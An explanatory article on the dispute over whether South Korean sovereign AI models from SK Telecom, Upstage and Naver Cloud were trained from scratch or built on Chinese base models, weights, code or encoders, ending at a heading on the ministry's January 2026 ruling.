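# Foreign base models or training from scratch: the dispute over SK Telecom's sovereign AI claims

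## What does it mean to train a model from scratch, and what did Korea's project ask for?

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and change without depending on a foreign supplier. South Korea has made it a national goal, and in 2025 SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, presented itself as one of its builders. That July the company released A.X 4.0, a Korean language model built on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Critics objected that a model with Chinese foundations could hardly make Korea independent. The following winter, Upstage, an AI startup, and Naver Cloud, part of the group behind Korea's main search portal, faced similar objections during a government competition to build independent Korean models. The disputes are about how much of a sovereign model has to be built domestically. Understanding them requires knowing how models are made and which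 parts a developer can take from someone else.

### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its developers first choose an architecture, which is the design of the network's layers, how they connect and how they compute. Almost every current language model uses some version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The architecture determines how many weights (also called parameters) the network has. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. A large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them.

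Next the developers initialise the weights, which mostly means filling them with small random numbers. A network in this state produces gibberish.

The next step is pre-training, in which the training software feeds the network trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code, and the network predicts the next token at each position. The penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1, and grows as p falls. The software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the penalty. After enough repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. Pre-training has usually used most of the computing budget.

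In post-training, the last stage, developers train the network further on example answers and reward it for good answers it generates, until the text predictor behaves like an assistant that follows instructions.

Training from scratch means starting from randomly initialised weights. Continual pre-training means taking a base model, which is already trained, and training it further at large scale on new text, in the Korean cases mostly Korean text. The arithmetic is the same in both, but the starting weights differ. A developer doing continual pre-training on Qwen starts from the weights Alibaba trained and gets a derivative model, one whose weights descend from another developer's, however long the further training goes on.

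So a company can truthfully say that it pre-trained such a model at large scale, and readers and reporters can easily take this to mean that it trained the model from scratch. *SK Telecom joins state-led project to advance Korean AI models* (Chung, 2025) describes SK Telecom's A.X series as "developed entirely from scratch" but mentions one paragraph later that A.X 4.0 uses continual pre-training.

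### What a developer can borrow

Using published design ideas is the least a lab can borrow. An engineer reads another lab's technical report and writes a version of its layer arrangement. The borrower gets the insight and the benefit of the other lab's failed experiments, but no learned weights. It could have written the code alone but might not have been able to invent the design. That is true of nearly every lab, since hardly any of them invented the transformer. Some Korean critics nonetheless use "from scratch" strictly enough to require an original architecture. SK Telecom was itself researching designs beyond the transformer when it applied to the government competition, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Releases Proprietary LLM 'A.X 3.1' as Open Source*.

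Inference code is the software that loads a finished model and runs it. It contains no learned weights either, and any team able to train a large model could write its own. Developers reuse existing code mostly for compatibility with other people's tools. Upstage and SK Telecom both gave this defence when critics traced some of their code to Chinese labs, according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*. But inference code has to match the network layer for layer, so a model that runs on another lab's unmodified code must have almost exactly that lab's architecture. Shared code is therefore decent evidence of who designed a model, but no evidence of who trained it.

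A plain language model handles only text. To let it process images or sound, developers attach an encoder, a separate network that converts them into a form the language model can use. A developer who borrows a trained encoder is using weights that another developer trained, though only for seeing or hearing. The encoder can be a sizeable part of the model. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* put the vision encoder at about 12 percent of the parameters in the Naver Cloud model that later caused controversy. The borrower can update the encoder's weights along with the rest of the model or freeze them, leaving them unchanged. A lab that can train a large language model can generally train an encoder too, and Naver Cloud said that it had its own vision technology and had chosen Alibaba's encoder for stability.

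Taking a whole trained base model is a much larger form of borrowing, because the borrower starts with everything that pre-training produced, including any gaps and slants that came from the original developer's choice of text. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser makes the general point in a white paper on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) that design and training choices shape both performance and risks. Further training changes some of what the borrower started with but leaves much of it in place. The borrower has the finished weights of an open-weight model, which anyone may download under the terms of its licence, but usually lacks the original training data and so could not repeat the training run.

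Of these questions, the hardest to answer from outside is whether the borrower could have made an equally good base model alone. Money is less of an obstacle than people tend to assume. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the computing cost of Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million. A Korean startup with fewer than 30 people trained that model from scratch. But Motif 3 came a year after A.X 4.0, and know-how in this field improves quickly. In July 2025, SK Telecom showed that it could train a 34-billion-parameter model from scratch, but that model was less than half the size of A.X 4.0, which has 72 billion parameters.

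The last kind of reuse, called distillation, can't be detected by comparing the models' weights directly. A developer asks a strong model, the teacher, many questions and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The student can start from random weights and still pick up much of the teacher's style and skill, along with some of its mistakes. People could write the same training examples by hand, but that would be far slower and more expensive. Labs also openly distill their own models. For example, SK Telecom (2025) advertised A.X K1, a later model with 519 billion parameters, as Korea's first "Teacher Model" for smaller ones.

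For the language model itself, "from scratch" in its ordinary sense rules out only one of these five, the base model. The term has no settled meaning for an attached encoder.

### The Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project

The phrase mattered in Korea because public money came to depend on it. On 20 June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), with three public agencies, began taking applications for what English-language reports variously call the Sovereign, Independent or Proprietary AI Foundation Model Project. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* traces the plan to the "World Best LLM" project, which an official had presented that February. Daum's *S. Korea kicks off national AI team competition for sovereign LLM* links the competition to the main campaign pledge of President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June and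 wanted to make Korea one of the world's leading AI powers. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), the project is meant to end technological, cultural and economic-security dependence on global models.

Teams were to aim for at least 95 percent of the performance of global models released within the previous six months, so the target would rise as better models came out. The target covered only performance. The cheapest way to get near it would have been to download the best foreign open-weight model and train it further on Korean text, so the project needed a separate rule about where a model came from.

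Fifteen consortia applied by the deadline of 21 July. Ten passed the document review, and on 4 August the ministry picked five, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI (an offshoot of a games company) and LG AI Research. Kakao and KT, two of the country's biggest technology firms, were not selected, nor was Motif Technologies, the maker of Motif 3. SK Telecom's partners included the game developer Krafton and Rebellions, which designs AI chips.

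The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) put the government's support for the five at a combined 200 billion won, then roughly $145 million. It came in three forms, which The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* sets out:

- Computing. Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research were each to get either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got none that year, because they had won the contract to lease chips to the project. They were to become eligible in the second half of 2026.
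- Data. The ministry set aside 10 billion won for joint purchases and 20 billion won for broadcast video, and gave each team a further 2.8 billion won to build datasets of its own.
- Staff. The government offered to share the cost of recruiting researchers from abroad, up to 2 billion won a year. Only Upstage asked for it.

Kan and colleagues estimate the project's total government budget at about $350 million, which they call "a rounding error compared to US labs".

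The ministry ran the project as a knockout. It planned to evaluate the teams every six months and drop one each time, going from five to four to three, until two winners remained at the end of 2026, with support continuing through 2027. In the first round, benchmarks counted for 40 percent of the score, expert review for 35 and user testing for 25. The original plan also gave teams credit for the number of derivative models that other developers built on their work, so the ministry accepted derivative models but wanted them built on Korean ones. The schedule has since slipped. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, expects the two finalists to be chosen in February 2027, and Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that the government had considered skipping the final evaluation.

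### What the eligibility rule covered

According to The Asia Business Daily's English translation of the standards, the 2025 call required a model to be "domestically developed from design to pre-training" and free of licensing problems arising from other developers' models. AJP describes the same rule and adds that models fine-tuned from foreign systems did not qualify.

The rules are clear enough about whole foreign base models. Alibaba designed and pre-trained Qwen, so a model built on it would fail the first condition. This would be true even if heavy retraining of Qwen escaped the exclusion of fine-tuning, which normally means shorter and narrower training than continual pre-training. A.X 4.0 therefore could not have been an entry, and SK Telecom submitted A.X K1 instead.

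A government can define a domestic model without requiring that it be trained from scratch. For a prize competition, NEDO, a Japanese public agency that funds industrial technology, counts a model as domestic if its developer is registered in Japan and has a development base there. The developer may train the model entirely from scratch or further train an existing base model from any country. A Japanese company that built a model the way SK Telecom built A.X 4.0 would have qualified.

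The Korean wording gave little detail beyond the case of the base model. "Design" might mean creating an original architecture, or only choosing the number and size of layers within a standard one. The wording did not cover inference code. It also left unclear whether "the model" included any encoder attached to the language model, which would determine whether a team could use a foreign encoder.

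The licensing condition is also hard to apply. Naver Cloud took its encoder from a version of Qwen that Alibaba released under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits free commercial use, so on one reading there was no issue. Some critics replied that Alibaba might change its terms. Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permissions irrevocably to users who keep to its conditions, so that worry is weaker for weights already released than for future versions, which Alibaba could decline to release.

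The ministry added to the confusion by using the looser phrase itself when it announced the five winners, praising them because they "seek to build foundation models from scratch". Yet in January 2026, with the disputes under way, a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. Interpretations of the call therefore differed. Some industry participants told AJP that it required domestic design and pre-training but did not forbid outside components. Choi Byungho, who directs Korea University's AI research institute, thought Naver Cloud's model was unlikely to qualify on a strict reading.

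The ministry first committed to a definition based on weights later that month, when it removed Naver Cloud and after all five teams had submitted their models. According to the briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a team had to initialise the weights and then form them through its own training.

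## Does a Qwen base undercut SK Telecom's claim to sovereign AI?

A.X 4.0 is not an independent model under the weights-based definition the ministry adopted in January 2026, and SK Telecom never entered it as one. It is less clear whether releasing it damages the company's wider claim to be building sovereign AI. That depends on how much of A.X 4.0 is SK Telecom's own work and on what the company can build without Qwen.

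### What SK Telecom added to Qwen

SK Telecom released A.X 4.0 on 3 July 2025 in two sizes, a standard model with 72 billion parameters and a Light model with 7 billion. (The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Open-Sources Korean-Language Specialized A.Dot LLM, "Available for Enterprise Use"* misprints these as 7.2 billion and 700 million, but AI Matters gives the correct figures.) The company ran the continual pre-training on its own supercomputer, Titan.

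SK Telecom also replaced Qwen's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Qwen's tokenizer breaks Korean into many small pieces, which makes Korean text slower and more expensive to process. The replacement has a vocabulary of 102,400 tokens, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), compared with about 152,000 for Qwen 2.5. SK Telecom says the new tokenizer uses about 33 percent fewer tokens than OpenAI's GPT-4o for the same Korean input.

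Swapping a tokenizer takes real work, because the model has to learn new weights for every token the old vocabulary lacked, but it leaves most of the inherited network in place. The 72B model stores 8,192 weights for each token at the input and another 8,192 at the output. Even if SK Telecom relearned all of these weights, they would total about 1.7 billion, a little over 2 percent of the model.

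The model's documentation, SK Telecom's *A.X 4.0* (2025), includes scores for the unmodified Qwen 2.5, so one can roughly separate SK Telecom's contribution from Alibaba's:

| Benchmark | Subject | A.X 4.0 (72B) | Qwen 2.5 (72B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | Exam knowledge, in Korean | 78.3 | 66.4 | 72.5 |
| CLIcK | Korean language and culture | 83.5 | 72.6 | 80.2 |
| LongBench | Long documents | 56.7 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
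| MMLU | Exam knowledge, in English | 86.6 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 74.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 79.3 | 81.7 | 86.0 |

The further training added 11 or 12 points on the two Korean tests, moving the model from well behind GPT-4o to ahead of it. Scores for English knowledge barely changed, and those for mathematics and programming fell slightly. The contrast is sharper for the small model, for which SK Telecom lists gains over Qwen 2.5 7B of almost 15 points on KMMLU and 0.03 on MMLU. So the Korean ability comes largely from SK Telecom's training, and most of the general ability comes from the Qwen base.

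SK Telecom lists the 72B model under Alibaba's Qwen licence, which came with the base weights, but released the 7B version under Apache 2.0. The company's overview page, *A.X LLM Series*, gives Apache 2.0 for the whole series, which conflicts with the documentation that accompanies the 72B weights. The Qwen licence permits commercial use, but a company whose product passes 100 million monthly users has to ask Alibaba for separate permission. Korea has about 52 million people, so this requirement is unlikely to matter unless SK Telecom takes the model abroad.

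### The argument against the Qwen base

No named critic of the Qwen base from July or August 2025 has come to light. The Asia Business Daily mentioned Qwen prominently in its launch report and quoted nobody objecting to it. The argument is easy enough to reconstruct, though, and the ministry's exclusion of derivative models seems to rest on similar reasoning:

1. A country has sovereign AI only if it can build, run and change its models without depending on a foreign supplier.
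2. A.X 4.0 owes most of its ability to weights that Alibaba trained.
3. SK Telecom could not have produced comparable weights itself, so it will need Alibaba again for its next model.
4. Therefore SK Telecom can't provide Korea with sovereign AI.

Running A.X 4.0 requires nothing from Alibaba. SK Telecom stressed this at the launch, saying customers could install the model on their own servers and keep company data in-house. Local installation is a good answer to fears that Korean data will flow to China, but it has no bearing on who can build the next model.

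It is also possible to change the model, as the Korean scores show. But none of the 18 benchmarks SK Telecom reported for the 72B model tests for slants inherited from Alibaba's training text.

SK Telecom also disclosed the base, with the words "Built on the open-source Qwen2.5 model" in the second sentence of its documentation. The company therefore did not hide where the model came from, but the model still depends on Qwen. SK Telecom was less careful elsewhere. The overview page opens by calling the entire A.X series "independently developed by SK Telecom", and explains only further down that half of the series started as someone else's model. The technical report for A.X K1 calls A.X 4.0 an "in-house" model. In *Proprietary AI Foundation Model*, a column written after the ministry's selection in August 2025, chief technology officer Seung-hyun Yang counted among SK Telecom's strengths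 the "in-house models" that handle millions of daily call summaries, a job A.X 4.0 had been doing since May.

The most useful reply is that SK Telecom ran two lines of models in parallel. The overview page describes the A.X 3 series as "Sovereign AI developed from scratch" and the A.X 4 series as open-source models that the company improved through continual pre-training. By this description, A.X 4.0 was never the sovereign product. The company's executives mostly kept to the distinction. Kim Jiwon, head of its AI Model Lab, promoted A.X 4.0 as a model for Korean businesses. Kim Tae-yoon, who leads foundation models, talked about sovereign AI when the company released A.X 3.1 three weeks later.

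The reply is meant to rebut the claim that SK Telecom couldn't have managed without Alibaba. It succeeds only if the models the company trained from scratch are good enough to fall back on.

In both of its later technical reports, SK Telecom also describes its goal as reducing reliance on foreign *proprietary* models. A.X 4.0 would meet that goal because Qwen 2.5, the model it is built on, is open-weight. A Korean company that replaces GPT-4o with A.X 4.0 relies less on foreign proprietary models, even though it now relies on a model from Alibaba. This aim is coherent, but weaker than full independence from foreign suppliers.

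### Did independence cost nine points?

SK Telecom released A.X 3.1, a 34-billion-parameter model it trained from scratch, on 24 July 2025. The model puts more emphasis on programming and mathematics than A.X 3.0. It scored 69.2 on KMMLU, 88 percent of A.X 4.0's score. Financial News' *SKT unveils independently developed 'A.X 3.1'* (2025) reports that it reached 90 percent of A.X 4.0's performance on tests of Korean language and culture.

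Model size alone could account for roughly half of the nine-point KMMLU gap between A.X 4.0 and A.X 3.1, so the gap may overstate what SK Telecom loses by doing without Alibaba's model. A.X 4.0 is a little more than twice as large as A.X 3.1, and larger models score higher on tests like this whoever trains them. SK Telecom's own figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Going from 7B to 72B, a little over three doublings, adds about 17 points to Qwen 2.5's KMMLU score and about 14 to A.X 4.0's, or four to five points per doubling.

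The other half doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights either. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen 2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens before SK Telecom added anything, so A.X 4.0 also benefited from a very long training run that SK Telecom did not pay for. To measure the effect of the weights alone, SK Telecom would have to train a 72B model from scratch, with comparable data and total computing, and compare it with A.X 4.0.

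The unmodified 72B Qwen model scored almost three points below SK Telecom's much smaller A.X 3.1 on KMMLU, so for Korean knowledge, training on enough Korean text mattered more than having Alibaba's weights. This counts against the idea that SK Telecom was helpless without those weights, although KMMLU is a limited measure of general reasoning, where Qwen contributed most.

### A.X K1 and the DeepSeek charge

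In the same August 2025 column, Yang promised "a completely new model from scratch" for the government competition. SK Telecom presented that model, A.X K1, on 30 December alongside the other teams' models. K1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 192 small subnetworks, called experts, plus one that is always on. A router chooses eight of the 192 for each token, so only 33 billion parameters are active at a time. SK Telecom trained K1 on roughly 10 trillion tokens over 73 days, starting with 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips and soon expanding to 1,536.

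Digital Today reports that unnamed critics said K1 partly resembled a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. SK Telecom replied that the issue concerned only the code for running the model and had nothing to do with whether it had trained K1 from scratch.

K1's code resembles DeepSeek-V3's because the two models have similar designs. In its technical report, SK Telecom credits DeepSeek-V3 for multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens so that long texts take less memory. K1 also uses a DeepSeek technique for spreading work evenly among the experts. Several dimensions also match: both models have 61 layers, represent each token internally with 7,168 numbers, and use experts of the same width, with eight chosen per token and one shared.

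Still, SK Telecom was right that this doesn't settle where the weights came from, and the available evidence suggests that it trained them itself. K1 has 64 attention heads (the units that compare tokens with one another) in each layer, while DeepSeek-V3 has 128. It also has 192 experts per layer instead of 256, a different tokenizer and an extra normalisation step. To start from DeepSeek's weights, SK Telecom would have had to remove half the heads and a quarter of the experts, then train the model further to recover the lost performance, which is possible but would be a strange choice. The report also describes the trial and error one would expect from a team building a new model. For example, the engineers tested a form of attention that needed less computation and worked well in small experiments, but dropped it because it was unreliable in larger trial runs. SK Telecom also published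 the finished weights, so anyone who suspects copying can check them. SK Telecom announced in *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* that K1 had passed the project's first evaluation.

So the company's answer about the weights was correct, but it left out too much about the design. The company would have done better to say that K1 borrowed much of its architecture from DeepSeek's published work and that such borrowing is normal. Its own report made the borrowing clear about two weeks later.

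The report also reveals a link to Qwen that the DeepSeek charge missed. SK Telecom used the A.X 4.0 family to prepare K1's training data:

- A.X 4.0 Light rewrote Korean web pages and turned material into other formats, such as questions and answers.
- A vision-language model, A.X 4.0 VL Light, extracted text from a huge collection of PDF files.
- A.X 4.0 itself, along with open models that SK Telecom doesn't name, turned difficult documents into step-by-step reasoning.

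SK Telecom says that the rewriting and the PDF extraction together contributed trillions of tokens. Not all of this counts as distillation from Qwen, because a model that copies text out of a PDF adds almost nothing of its own, and one that rewrites a web page mostly passes on what the page already contained. Training on a teacher's reasoning steps is different, because the student learns how the teacher works through a problem. SK Telecom also had language models write explanations from their own knowledge, which is fairly clearly distillation, but it doesn't identify those models.

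K1 therefore has no weights from Qwen, as far as anyone has shown, but models built on Qwen generated some of its training data. This makes no difference under a definition based on weights, but it matters for the argument about dependence, because SK Telecom's from-scratch model was easier to build when the company already had a good Korean model with a Chinese base.

K1's results also suggest that SK Telecom gave up some performance for independence. With its step-by-step "thinking" mode off, K1 scored 73.0 on KMMLU and 77.2 on CLIcK, both below A.X 4.0's scores from six months earlier. With thinking on, it scored 80.2 and 84.9. On KMMLU-Pro, a harder test based on professional licensing exams, K1 scored 68.1 with thinking on, while A.X 4.0 had scored 72.4 without it. This comparison is also imperfect, since K1 uses fewer than half as many parameters per token and SK Telecom built it in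 about four months. But in January 2026, a Korean customer who mainly wanted quick answers about Korea might reasonably have preferred the older model.

### A.X K2 and the question of what is new

That had changed by 29 July 2026, when SK Telecom released A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), K2 with thinking on scored 80.5 on KMMLU-Pro and 91.6 on CLIcK, two Korean benchmarks, while Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.5 scored 78.4 and 88.4. SK Telecom therefore no longer needs Alibaba's weights to match Alibaba in Korean. K2 was also ahead in competition mathematics, but it trailed Qwen 3.5 on graduate-level science questions and was far behind on Terminal Bench, a test of carrying out tasks on a computer (36.0 against 51.3). Qwen 3.5 is also a considerably smaller model.

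K2's training run was modest by the standards of large models. SK Telecom used 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, or roughly 860,000 chip-hours. K1 took just under 2.7 million chip-hours on the older H200s. SK Telecom also trained K2 on fewer tokens than K1, 8.5 trillion in all. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 나선 SKT 'A.X K2'…성능 향상 비결은 데이터 '옥석 가리기'*, reports that the company says it gathered more than 16 trillion tokens and kept the half with the most educational value and suitable difficulty.

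SK Telecom's Korean announcement, *SK텔레콤, 독파모 2차 모델 공개… 산업 현장·국민 일상 AI 확산 나선다* (2026), credits much of the improvement to Sparse Gated Attention, an architecture it describes as developed in-house. *SKT's A.X K2 Outperforms Chinese Models in Math and Korean* (Yun, 2026) calls the architecture proprietary. The technical report's account is more complicated.

In ordinary attention, the model compares every token with every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. K2 has a small extra network, the indexer, that uses little computation to score the earlier tokens and select the 2,048 most relevant. The model then applies full attention only to those, which make up 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token text. DeepSeek published this method with its V3.2 model.

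"Gated" means that K2 multiplies the output of each attention head by σ(W*q*), where *q* is a compressed representation of the current token, W is a matrix of learned weights and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This lets the network reduce the output of a head that isn't useful. Zihan Qiu and colleagues published this method in 2025, and several of them also co-wrote Alibaba's Qwen3 report. Qiu also led the papers behind K2's other new stabilising component, Gated Norm, and its main method for balancing the experts.

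SK Telecom's own contributions are the combination and a way of training the indexer with less compute. The indexer has to learn which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. DeepSeek first trained it against attention over the whole text, which takes a lot of compute. SK Telecom trained the indexer from the outset only on the tokens it had selected, and found this much faster, with a negligible difference in quality. On LongBench, the model scored 62.80 before the switch to sparse attention and 62.99 after it. K2 also processes inputs of 120,000 tokens 35 percent faster than K1, though it is slower at 32,000 without further optimisations.

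This is solid engineering, and "developed in-house" fairly describes the combination and the training shortcut, but not the two main ingredients, which both came from Chinese research. K2 is still a transformer, so the company has yet to fulfill the promise in Yang's column that it would "ultimately" go beyond that design.

As with K1, SK Telecom used A.X 4.0 to help generate training data for K2. The technical report mentions Qwen3 only as a source of design ideas and of the format for switching thinking on, and Qwen 3.5 only as a competitor in the benchmarks. Qwen could still have had a larger role, because SK Telecom says that "stronger open-source models" also generated data and that a larger teacher model labelled the examples used to train its quality filter, but doesn't name any of these models. Most of the text was foreign anyway. SK Telecom puts the planned mix for the first and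 longest stage at about 73 percent English and 15 percent Korean, with a collection from Nvidia as the largest single source of English web text.

K1 and K2 accept only text, so neither contains an image or speech encoder. But SK Telecom announced three lightweight multimodal models alongside K2, and Yun mentions a speech model, A.X K2 ALM, that the company may use for customer-service calls. The technical report covers only the text model and gives no origin for any image or speech encoder. Using a foreign lab's pretrained encoder would be the kind of borrowing that had already got Naver Cloud into trouble.

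## What did the other consortia reuse, and why was only Naver Cloud ruled out?

As far as anyone has shown, Naver Cloud was the only one of the five teams to submit a model containing another lab's trained weights, and the science ministry ruled it out for that reason. Upstage faced a more serious accusation, that its whole model was a retrained Chinese one, but the evidence for this was soon discredited.

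### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. The company's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 102.6 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Upstage trained it on about 20 trillion tokens using 480 Nvidia B200 chips.

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub arguing that Solar Open was a derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, Ko called it "highly regrettable" that a suspected copy had gone into a taxpayer-funded project. The ministry was due to eliminate a team two weeks later, and a derivative model would have broken the competition's basic rule.

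Ko's main evidence came from the normalisation weights. In each layer, a model rescales the numbers passing through it to keep them in a stable range, then multiplies each one by a learned weight. Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air both represent a token internally with 4,096 numbers, so each normalisation step has 4,096 weights, and Ko could compare the two models' lists position by position. Ko measured their cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. Sionic AI later gave the original figure as 0.99, while KoreaTechDesk, a startup news site, reported 96.8 percent.

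Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the next day at the company's Seoul office. Digital Today reports that about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched online at the same time. Kim showed them training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and compared these records to a "parenting diary". The model's training loss, a measure of its prediction error, started high and fell gradually, while its MMLU scores rose.

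This is what training from random weights looks like. A model that started from GLM's weights would have made good predictions almost immediately, or soon after adjusting to a new tokenizer. A company could fake a log, but faking a series of working checkpoints would be much harder. The ministry's panel of ten outside experts later examined the teams' training logs as well.

### Why a similarity of 0.99 means little

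Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. One multiplies the matching entries, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a similarity of 2.99/3.02, or 0.99, even though the third number is the smallest in the first list and the largest in the second. Subtracting each list's mean of 1.0 leaves (0, 0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0, 0.1). The similarity of these is −0.5, so the first score was high only because all six numbers were close to 1.

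Developers usually start all normalisation weights at 1, and the weights mostly stay positive during training, so two models' lists of them will point in roughly the same direction whether or not the models are related. Kim compared Ko's method to opening two English dictionaries and pointing out that their contents are similar.

Subtracting the means first fixes this and turns cosine similarity into the Pearson correlation. Upstage did this for its public session. Sionic AI then did the same in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and withdrew its earlier technical conclusion. It also added two models for comparison: INTELLECT-3, which the American company Prime Intellect fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

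| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tuned from GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The 0.95 in the first row is an average over all layers, and the most similar layer reached 0.99. By Ko's original measure, Solar Open resembles Microsoft's model at least as much as it resembles GLM. Sionic AI also compared each layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. In a derivative model, matching layers should be clearly more similar than mismatched ones, but the averages were 0.950 for matching layers and 0.940 for mismatched ones.

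The low correlation doesn't quite prove independence. INTELLECT-3 is an easy case because light fine-tuning barely moved its normalisation weights, and long continual pre-training would move them further. Someone could also hide a model's origin by reordering the 4,096 positions consistently throughout the network, which would destroy the correlation without changing how the model behaves. Sionic AI was therefore right to conclude only that normalisation weights can't settle the question, and to recommend methods that examine more of the network. Upstage's training records are the main evidence that clears it.

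Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim correctly said that the normalisation weights make up only about 0.0004 percent of Solar Open, since two sets of 4,096 weights in each of 48 layers come to about 393,000. But Kim also said this showed that the other 99.9996 percent was completely different from other models. That does not follow, because the comparison covered only the normalisation weights.

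Kim also pointed out that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 entries in Solar Open's vocabulary, or 41 percent, also appear in the other model's. That fairly answers the charge that Upstage had copied a tokenizer, but it doesn't show who trained the network. A.X 4.0, for example, is a derivative of Qwen even though SK Telecom replaced Qwen's tokenizer when it built the model.

### What Upstage did take from others

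Ko's analysis disappeared from public view. In a follow-up post reported by the Asia Business Daily, Ko instead claimed that Solar Open appeared to have used most of GLM's training code, and that developers who do this customarily disclose it. Upstage replied that this was impossible because the major open-source labs don't publish their training code.

However, Upstage had borrowed design choices. In its technical report, dated three days after the public session, Upstage wrote that it had compared its settings with those of four other models and stayed close to the "proven designs" of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Solar Open routes each token to eight of 128 experts, plus one that is always on. Upstage chose some other settings by testing smaller models. It also used experts in every layer, whereas GLM's first layers are ordinary ones without experts.

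The company had also reused inference code. It said it had taken parts of an open-source codebase from the AI platform Hugging Face and had since corrected the licence notice to credit the source. Upstage called the licence Apache 2.0 and AJP called it MIT, but both licences permit reuse with attribution. Ko's complaint about credit had some merit, although the claim about the weights was wrong. Ko later apologised on social media, which ended the dispute for the time being, according to Digital Today.

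### The encoders in Naver Cloud's models

Naver Cloud released two models on 29 December 2025, which the Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils 'Omni Model'* describes as its first results under the government project. HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think is a reasoning model that handles text and images. The smaller HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni can take in and produce text, images and sound. Naver called the 8B Omni its main model for the project, though most of the controversy was about the 32B Think.

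In early January, AJP's *Naver's sovereign AI plan questioned over use of China's open-source technology* reported that the 32B model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver acknowledged this, so the facts were not in dispute as they had been with Upstage. According to AJP, an analysis found a cosine similarity of 99.5 percent between the encoder's weights and Qwen's. Depending on which weights the analysis covered, this could be much better evidence than Ko's 0.99, because most weights in a network are scattered around zero, and two independently trained sets of such weights would have a similarity close to zero. Since Naver acknowledged using the encoder, the similarity score isn't needed to establish the reuse.

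The similarity was 0.995 rather than 1, so somebody had changed the weights a little. For two lists of equal magnitude, a similarity of 0.995 means the difference between them has about a tenth of that magnitude. Such a change fits Naver Cloud's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), which says the company kept updating the encoder throughout training so that it would learn Korean landmarks and dense Korean text.

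The 8B Omni took more from other labs. Naver Cloud's report on that model, *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), describes four parts for taking in images and sound:

- The vision encoder follows the one in the 32B Think, and Naver again updated it for Korean material.
- The audio encoder comes from Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio. Alibaba had itself started from the weights of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Naver kept this encoder frozen throughout.
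- The image tokenizer, an existing one called TA-Tok, turns pictures into tokens that the language model can read and generate. Naver kept it frozen as well.
- The audio tokenizer does the same for speech, and it too had already been through training elsewhere.

Naver pre-trained the language model on text, then trained it on roughly four trillion more tokens of mixed text, images and sound. It also trained its own decoder for turning image tokens back into pictures. This supports Naver's main defence that it had built the core of the model entirely with its own technology. The company likened the vision encoder to an "optic nerve" that passes signals to the part that understands them, and said it could replace the Qwen components whenever it wanted.

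The optic-nerve comparison suits the 32B Think better than the 8B Omni. *HyperCLOVA X OMNI* (2026), which Naver published the day before the ruling, promotes the 8B Omni as a single integrated model, in contrast to systems that join separate models. If sight and hearing make the model special, it is hard to treat the components that provide them as accessories.

### The ruling of 15 January 2026

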